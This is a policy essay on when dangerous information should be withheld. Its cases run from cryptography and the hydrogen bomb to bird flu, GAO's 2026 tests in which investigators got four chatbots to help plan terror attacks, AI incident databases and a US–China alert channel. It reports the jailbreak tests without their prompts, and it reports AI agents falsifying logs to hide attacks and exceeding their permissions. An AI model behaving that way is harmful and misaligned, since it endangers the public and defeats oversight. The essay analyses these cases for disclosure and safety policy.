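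A second secret from the same period did more direct harm. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher for the US government discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers. They strengthened their own cipher against it and, after talks with the NSA, told nobody else. Academics rediscovered the attack around 1990 and used it to break several ciphers designed in the meantime by people who didn't know about it, including one from Japan's main telephone company. This is consistent with the view that hiding a weakness leads others to repeat it.

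The NSA had reason to worry, since foreign governments and criminals also use strong encryption. What the agency can no longer read is secret, so outsiders cannot fully weigh the harms against the benefits. But the NSA has also come to rely on open research. In 2001 the US government adopted a new standard cipher, designed by two Belgians, after a public contest in which anyone could try to break the entries. Two years later it allowed agencies to use the cipher to protect top-secret information.

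### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret in the United States from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from library books. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Officials do not have to classify it, as they do with most secrets, and need to act only if they want to release it.

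In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how the hydrogen bomb works. He used public sources and interviews, and he wanted to show that secrecy was stifling debate about weapons policy. When the magazine sent part of the article to the Department of Energy to be checked, the government sued to stop publication.

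In March Judge Robert Warren ruled for the government. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage free speech, but wrongly ruling against the government might help bring about a nuclear war. This argument from irreversible harm justifies too much. If the harm is terrible enough, even the smallest chance of it outweighs any loss of free speech, and a court need not ask how much the article would help anyone build a bomb. Physicists disagreed about how much it would help. Hans Bethe, who had helped build the first atomic bombs, supported the government, while Ray Kidder, who worked at a government weapons laboratory, thought the ideas were already within reach of other countries.

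The government had also failed to keep the information secret. A researcher helping the defence found a report with similar information on the open shelves of a government library, after officials had declassified it by mistake. On 16 September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the disputed material. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. The appeals court never ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional, so the doctrine still stands.

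The lawsuit probably did some of the harm it was meant to prevent. By fighting so hard, the government made an obscure magazine's article famous and told foreign weapons designers that an amateur was roughly right. Nobody has publicly traced a weapon to the article, although a country that had used it would be unlikely to say so. A hydrogen bomb also requires an atomic bomb, rare materials and a large industry, all much harder to get than the article.

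### The bird-flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 bird-flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, created versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

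In December the US government's biosecurity advisory board, made up mostly of outside scientists, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. People who needed those details to protect public health would get them privately. The recommendation was very close to justified confidentiality.

The plan failed because no system existed for sharing the details with flu laboratories around the world while keeping them from everyone else, and freedom-of-information and export laws made one hard to set up. Countries that monitored sick birds, many of them in Asia, were among those that most needed to know which changes in the virus to look for. In February 2012, participants in a meeting at the World Health Organization, most of them flu researchers, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

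The board reversed its advice at the end of March, after seeing revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The majority thought the papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the details could help countries watch for dangerous strains. Fouchier had also made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that the experts who briefed the board had an interest in seeing the work published. The Dutch government granted Fouchier an export licence in April, and both papers had appeared by the end of June.

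The clarification was worth the delay, and the board publicly corrected itself and explained why. Nobody has traced an outbreak or attack to the papers, but this is only weak evidence that they were safe to publish, since such attacks are very rare anyway. The board also had to judge the papers after they were finished, when most of its options were bad. Bostrom mentions another option, investing less in discovering certain kinds of information. For work like this, the best time for a security review is before anyone funds the experiment.

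### Four chatbots and the Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, had to make a similar choice about AI in 2026, after its investigators persuaded four popular chatbots to help plan terrorist attacks. Kevin Walsh, a director at the agency, told Cybernews that staff had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026). They decided to publish the finding and withhold the methods.

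GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, covers spring tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to MeriTalk (2026), a news site that covers government technology, investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The investigators posed as ordinary users, and the developers did not know about the tests.

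*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, describes the procedure. A test ended when the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours if it had not. The investigators first tried prompts from published research, which failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised, using what GAO calls common techniques, and got usable information from every chatbot in under 12 hours. The failure of the published prompts may support openness, since it suggests that developers had learned to defend against methods they could read about.

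GAO showed the results to experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the suggested sites. It judged the plans largely viable, meaning that a person could probably carry them out, not that an attack would succeed. Walsh told Cybernews that the two bomb plans were "free of hallucinations", but one chatbot chose a convention centre on a date with no scheduled event. The plans for the grid included inaccurate maps and did not account for walls that would have blocked the view of a target.

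Anthropic raised the most important objection. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), it complained that GAO had no baseline, so nobody can tell how much a chatbot adds to what a person could find without one. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports GAO's reply that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Yet GAO wrote in its summary that the chatbots did within hours what would otherwise take "weeks or months". Its tests don't support that comparison because it timed only the chatbots.

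OpenAI argued that GAO's report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. The company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and concluded that three, less than 1%, fell short of its policies. But an attacker may need only one or two bad answers, and can keep asking. OpenAI also tried the same requests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said it refused more of them, though nobody outside the company has checked this. Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, also said their products had improved since the spring.

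GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO's tests were too few for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to compare the chatbots. Even if only half of such attempts succeeded, four tries in a row would all succeed by chance about one time in 16. But GAO showed that a determined user could get past each chatbot's safeguards at least once, so the safeguards are not reliable.

GAO withheld the prompts and the methods for getting past the safeguards because disclosing them could help others repeat the tests. It also didn't say which chatbot had produced which plan. Doing so would have pointed attackers to a weak product and might have led readers to rank products that had been tested on different tasks. The public still learned which four products had failed and what kinds of attack they had helped with.

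The developers may not have received what they needed. Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify the findings, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes the company's request for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results". OpenAI evidently had the requests made to its own chatbot, either from GAO or from its own records. If GAO hasn't given Anthropic the same information, it is keeping the method from one of the few organisations that can use it to fix the problem.

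GAO could publish partly because it answers to Congress. The White House could tell the Commerce Department's testing unit to stop releasing its assessments, but it has no such authority over GAO. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the work, was due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee and promised an early hearing on AI risks.

### Testing models for nuclear secrets

GAO's tests covered conventional bombs and the power grid. An outside researcher testing a chatbot's knowledge of nuclear weapons would also face a legal problem. A model trained on public documents might combine them into a correct weapon description that appears in none of them. The born-secret doctrine could make that answer secret as soon as the chatbot produced it, even though no official had seen it. The law predates chatbots, and no court is known to have decided how it applies to them.

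A careful tester probably wouldn't go to prison, because the main criminal penalties for disclosing nuclear secrets require intent to harm the United States or help another country, or reason to believe the information will be used that way. But the government can ask a court to block publication without proving bad intentions, as it did with *The Progressive*. Even emailing the developer a warning would involve passing on the answer.

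The tester also can't easily find out whether the chatbot's answer is dangerous. A wrong answer may be harmless, but the people who could recognize it as wrong have security clearances and aren't allowed to confirm or deny it. A university lawyer would sensibly advise testing something else. Nobody knows how many researchers have avoided the subject for this reason.

Governments can do this testing themselves. In 2024 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons began testing Anthropic's models in a classified setting, and the next year the company announced a filter it had developed with the agency to detect dangerous nuclear questions. This gets the findings to the developer, which is the most urgent need. But the public has to trust a company and an agency that both have reasons to say the model is safe. Congress could let approved outside laboratories run such tests and publish only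 how often a model gave a dangerous answer. It could also give them legal protection for what they came across during the tests.

### Proposals to restrict AI research papers

Some people want to restrict research that makes AI more powerful, in addition to instructions for specific attacks. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it should be illegal to publish research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques, because they expect that a sufficiently capable AI would kill everyone. Later that year, their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a draft treaty under which governments would limit the computing power used to train AI and ban some research that would undermine the limit.

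A treaty that restricted only computer chips would weaken as researchers published ways to train equally good models with less computing power. By one common estimate, the amount required falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer who stayed within a fixed limit could, after two years, build a model that would have required nine times the limit at the start.

Other proposals aim to keep AI research from a rival country. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban exports of American AI technology and intellectual property to China. Critics feared the bill could criminalize posting a model or technical paper that anyone in China could download.

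It is hard to define what such laws should cover, because a paper that explains how a model reasons may help one laboratory detect deception and another build a stronger model. Secrecy may also delay others only briefly. Researchers at Stanford and GCHQ, for example, found the same methods within a few years of each other. If a law banned only publication, companies could still use discoveries that outside safety researchers could no longer read about. The draft treaty avoids this problem by banning the research too, but governments would then have to check what people are working on as well as what they publish.

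There are also legal and political objections. In 1999 a US appeals panel ruled that export restrictions on encryption software violated free speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could settle the question. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's warning that many insiders draw their power mainly from access to secrets, and so have a reason to see danger in publication. A treaty would give such insiders authority over a whole science.

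Whether these losses are justified depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks AI progress is. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, gaining more time easily justifies losing some safety research. If the main danger is that people will misuse particular AI abilities, governments can restrict the instructions for misuse and leave the rest of the research open. The older cases can't settle this, because officials in those cases never tried to halt a whole field of research, and the field they came closest to halting, cryptography, turned out to be worth having.

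### A test for justified confidentiality

The cases suggest four questions to ask when a government says that information is too dangerous to publish.

| Case | Does an attacker need the withheld part? | Do those who can fix the problem receive it? | Is there an end date? | Can someone independent review the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy orders on cryptography, 1978 | Seldom; it helped defenders more | No | One year, but renewable | Limited appeal within the government |
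| *The Progressive*, 1979 | Partly, but other obstacles were much larger | There was no flaw to fix | No | Yes, a court |
| First advice on bird flu, 2011 | Probably | Intended, but nobody had a way to do it | No | Partly; the advisers were mostly outside scientists |
| GAO's chatbot tests, 2026 | Yes | Unclear for Anthropic | None announced | Congress can question GAO |

Before withholding information, officials should have to say what an attacker could do with it that he couldn't do without it, and that answer should decide whether they withhold it. Often they instead point out that the information is about something dangerous, as they did with *The Progressive*. A chatbot's failure rate gives an attacker very little help, whereas a working prompt could save him days.

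The second question is the most urgent, because withholding the method is safe only if somebody is using it to make repairs. A state that keeps a software flaw secret for its own hackers does not meet that condition. The bird-flu plan shows that good intentions are not enough, and that a list of recipients and a way to reach them must be in place before the details are withheld from the public.

An end date matters because officials rarely have a reason of their own to reopen a decision to withhold research. For a fault in a chatbot, the obvious date is when the developer has fixed it or withdrawn the model. If no fix is possible, officials could set a date a year ahead and publish the reason for each extension. Some information, such as the recipe for a virus, may stay dangerous for decades, but a scheduled review would still show whether it had become common knowledge, as parts of the hydrogen-bomb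 secret had by 1979.

Independent review is the hardest condition to meet, because the people who understand the danger usually have a stake in the decision. The NSA wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and many of the flu experts wanted their field's work published. A judge has no such stake but may not be able to tell which physicist is right. The born-secret doctrine makes review harder, because information becomes secret without anyone deciding that it should. Someone did decide to classify the American benchmark for new AI models, so a reviewer could ask that person to justify the decision. The 1981 plan for cryptography papers included an advisory committee that could hear both sides but could not overrule the NSA or an author. A reviewer for AI secrets would need technical advice from both sides, access to the withheld material and the power to order its release.

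## How much governments hide, and what has exposed it

To measure how much a government hides, researchers need either a second source for the same facts or a detectable pattern in the false figures. Economists have done this for Chinese data on air pollution and accidental deaths. Few such sources exist so far for AI failures, and nobody knows what share of these failures stays hidden in any country.

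### Pollution readings and death ceilings

Chinese local officials used to report the air pollution figures on which their superiors judged them. In the early 2010s, the central government introduced automatic monitors that sent readings directly to Beijing and the public. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2022) made 654 separate comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after the change. Cities switched on different days, and the weather was unlikely to worsen in all of them on those days, so a sudden jump in reported pollution would probably come from the change in measurement.

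Reported levels of PM10 (particles small enough to inhale) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had been about a quarter too low. Poor instruments, rather than dishonesty, may explain some of the gap. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the change, so the low figures had probably kept some people from protecting themselves.

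Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang had no second source to compare with China's official figures for accidental deaths, so in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017) they looked for a pattern in the figures themselves. From 2004, each province had yearly "death ceilings" for various kinds of accidents, including those at work. Officials whose province exceeded a ceiling could lose their chance of promotion. Reported deaths were often just below the ceiling and much less often just above it. Officials can make workplaces safer, but they can't control the number of deaths precisely enough to explain this pattern, so some were probably adjusting the figures.

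This method is better at detecting concealment than at measuring it. A province with 508 deaths and a ceiling of 500 has to hide only eight to meet it. The ceilings may also have saved lives. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that gave city officials similar incentives, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall was real because officials may have hidden some deaths.

The same test might work on AI incidents. China's rules on cyber incidents grade them partly by the size of the loss, so a cluster of reported losses just below the threshold for a higher grade would suggest that companies were understating them. But outsiders can't run the test unless the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes the figures.

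### Figures that held up, and gaps in democracies

Other Chinese figures have held up when checked. Liang and colleagues (2016), in *PM2.5 data reliability, consistency, and air quality assessment in five Chinese cities*, compared three years of official readings, starting in January 2013, with readings from monitors at nearby US diplomatic posts. The two sources gave highly consistent assessments of air quality in all five cities. This doesn't contradict Greenstone and colleagues, because the official readings came from the new monitoring system. But automation doesn't stop all cheating. In 2016 officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into air monitors to lower the readings, and a court later sent several people to prison for it.

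The United States gave up part of this check in March 2025, when the State Department stopped sharing air quality data from its embassies and consulates, citing its budget.

American pollution data have their own, much smaller bias. Many US monitors sample the air only once every six days, on a public schedule. Eric Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air over these monitors was about 1.6% cleaner on sampling days. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days. The readings were accurate, but they came from days when people had a reason to pollute less.

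Workplace injuries are a worse case. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues (2006) matched Michigan responses to the official US employer survey against other records, such as compensation claims, and found that the survey had missed 61% of work-related injuries and illnesses. Including an estimate of cases missing from every record raised this to as much as 68%. Employers caused many of these omissions and nobody ordered them, so the undercount is mostly not suppression. But it shows that a free press and independent courts don't guarantee a complete count.

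Luis Martínez (2022) compared autocracies and democracies more directly in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, using satellite measurements of light at night to check official growth figures. The same increase in light corresponded to more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and he estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. At that rate, a country that grew by 4% would report 5.4%. Night light is a rough measure of economic activity, but the gap remained when Martínez tested many other explanations.

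### What the AI incident databases contain

No AI incident database has a source as independent as satellite data. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the three main databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. About two-thirds came from the OECD's monitor, and the rest from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. All three depend largely on the press. AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", so a failure that a government keeps secret doesn't count.

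Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the AIID and AIAAIC databases in May 2024. The table lists the countries that AIAAIC linked to its 905 entries and gives rates based on rounded populations.

| Country | Entries | Share of all entries | Entries per 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 46.9% | 12.7 |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 6.5% | 8.7 |
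| China | 53 | 5.9% | 0.4 |
| India | 21 | 2.3% | 0.1 |
| Canada | 18 | 2.0% | 4.5 |

China's rate in the table is about a twentieth of Britain's, but that doesn't mean AI is 20 times safer there. Censorship may explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because India censors far less than China and has an even lower rate. China and India may also have used less AI per person than Britain, and the databases depend on what their contributors read.

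AIID has no field for country, so its language bias is best judged from its sources. The eight news outlets that supplied the most reports, led by The Guardian with 143, all publish in English. Four named people submitted about half of AIID's 657 incidents. A story in Chinese or Hindi will therefore probably enter the database only if one of a few volunteers can read it or an English-language outlet covers it.

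Agarwal and Nene also note that reporting is voluntary and brings no reward, and that the entries seldom contain enough detail to judge an incident's cause or severity. They add that the two databases share only six data fields, which makes them hard to combine.

Companies do little to fill the gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 of their incidents with what the companies involved had told investors in US securities filings. In half of the cases, the company had never disclosed that type of risk, and companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Mandatory publication can also improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in their financial filings.

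### Why the safer-looking country may be more dangerous

Suppose two countries use AI equally. In one year, Country A has 100 incidents and 60% of them become public, while Country B has 200 and 5% become public.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Share that becomes public | 60% | 5% |
| Entries in the database | 60 | 10 |
| Incidents it would take to make an empty record surprising | 4 | 59 |

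B looks six times safer than A but is actually half as safe. A researcher could calculate the true number of incidents by dividing the number of entries by the share of incidents that becomes public, but nobody knows that share.

The last row covers a year with no reports. If each incident in A has a 60% chance of becoming public, the chance that four incidents all stay hidden is 0.4⁴, or about 3%, so an empty record is good evidence that A had fewer than four incidents. In B, each incident has a 95% chance of staying hidden, and it takes 59 incidents to bring the chance of no reports below 5%. Even this calculation overstates how informative B's empty record is, because it treats the incidents as independent. A censor who bans a whole subject hides all of them together, so an empty record is compatible with almost any number of incidents.

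Counting database entries also penalises openness. If B halved its incidents to 100 and let half become public, its entries would rise from 10 to 50, making it look five times as dangerous even though it had become twice as safe. A minister who expected to be judged by the database would therefore have a good reason to leave the reporting system unchanged.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the hidden share from two overlapping lists. If newspapers report 40 crashes, hospitals record 50, and 20 appear on both lists, the newspapers reported 20 of the hospitals' 50, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all crashes, the total is about 100. The Michigan study used a version of this method, but it works only if the lists are independent, and the AI databases' lists are not.

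Country A's 60% may be optimistic even for the United States, which has a free press. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about its agents, while Lemieux and Abouzeid collected only 18 agent incidents. The comparison is rough, because one incident can affect several organisations and many of the notices may concern trivial events.

### Logs, tests and victims abroad

Automatic logs are the closest AI equivalent of the pollution monitors. The monitors were useful because their readings bypassed the officials who had a reason to change them. A log that stays on a developer's server lacks that protection, and the AI agent itself may be able to alter it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which cites Reuters.

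One remedy is to compute a short code (a "hash") from each hour's log and immediately send it to an outside body. Any later change to the log would produce a different hash, so an investigator could detect tampering without the outside body having to see users' conversations. Hashing would not detect an entry that was false from the start, so the agent must not be able to write to its own log.

Even accurate logs would not reveal failures that look like normal use. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the log records the advice without marking it as a failure, and OpenAI's expensive search of its own records suggests that such failures are hard to find afterwards. A log that only the central government can read also wouldn't expose what that government wants to hide, since China's monitors exposed local officials partly because Beijing wanted them exposed.

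Researchers abroad can test openly released models without going through the developer's government. These tests show what a model can do, but not whether it has already hurt anyone. They would also miss failures that depend on a particular setting, such as a hospital's own data, and harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger phrase. This method currently exposes China more than the United States, because many leading Chinese models are open while the strongest American ones are closed.

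Victims in other countries can disclose an incident even if the developer's government wants it kept secret. Australia's prime minister could announce the Medicare breach without the US government's permission. But disclosure by foreign victims would not reveal near misses, failures that cause harm only in the developer's own country, or break-ins that the victim doesn't notice or can't trace. The victim's government may also prefer secrecy if the breach shows how poorly it protects its own systems.

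### Whistleblowers and confidential reports

Insiders can reveal failures that left no trace outside an organisation. Jiang Yanyong did this for SARS in Beijing, and anonymous insiders revealed that a chatbot had wrongly linked a Chinese ship to a nuclear weapons programme. The best figures on how often insiders reveal failures come from business. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that employees exposed 17% of them and the US securities regulator 7%.

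Financial rewards made a large difference to how often employees exposed fraud. In health care, where employees could often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovered, they exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Most employees whose names became known said they had been dismissed, pushed out or given different duties. Protection against dismissal may therefore be a weak incentive on its own for a well-paid AI engineer, who also has company shares to lose.

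Legal protection for insiders usually depends on whom they tell. California's SB 53 protects staff who manage the most serious safety risks at large AI developers if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or within the company, but not if they go to the press. American intelligence staff can take classified concerns to an inspector general or to Congress, but telling a reporter can be a crime. China's Cybersecurity Law protects only people who report to the authorities. Such laws offer little protection if the authorities themselves are hiding a failure.

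Whistleblowers would not expose failures that no insider recognised. They would probably also leave most routine near misses unreported, because few people risk a career over an event that hurt nobody.

Confidential reporting systems like aviation's are designed for near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's pilots.

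The US aviation regulator set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports and removing the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, but accidents and crimes are not protected. China's cyber reporting system has the flaw that the US corrected in 1976, because the CAC both receives the reports and punishes offenders.

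An AI version of NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation could work well for engineers who see an agent exceed its permissions and stop it in time. It would miss deliberate misconduct. It would also miss failures that nobody sees, which are likely to become more common as agents work alone for longer. Removing names would protect people less than it does in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so an engineer at a rival might identify the company from a description of the fault. NASA could delay reports or merge similar ones to hide their origin, but an unusual AI failure may have no similar reports to merge with. And because the reports are voluntary, their number can't show how often failures occur.

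### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed this to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Four days later China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had held a first dialogue on AI as part of US-China trade talks. Presidents Trump and Xi concluded the agreement at a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September.

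ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the agreement, which are almost the same. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's State Council announced a channel for "AI incidents". Both also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in or before November. Neither quoted passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for an alert or requires anyone to publish one.

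In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides could now contact each other directly about serious incidents involving AI models and warn each other as soon as possible, according to etnet's *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported a week later that it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

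Which incidents count depends on the definition. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. That would cover a breach like the Medicare one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That definition would exclude the Medicare breach and most of the agent incidents that became public in 2026.

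Triolo also said that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents, since a government can't share information it doesn't have. China is ahead here because its general rules on cyber incidents already cover some AI failures. The United States relies more on voluntary reporting by companies and on state laws.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for China and the United States to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. It argues that without notification there will be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. Outside safety researchers make a similar argument for publication, but under this proposal only the two governments would hold the record.

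Progress since then has been hard to judge. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's foreign ministry mentioned preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control, but did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The two sides set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

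The best argument for the channel is that it could prevent a misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would currently reassure the other. A confidential message could do that within hours, and a government might be more willing to send one if it expected the other side to keep it private. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

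That confidentiality would also let both governments know about a dangerous fault in a model while its users did not. The nuclear and health treaties provide for warnings to countries besides the two most powerful ones. The US–China agreement could partly address this without exposing secrets if it let the government that receives an alert tell developers and other countries the type of fault, but not its source, once the immediate danger was over.
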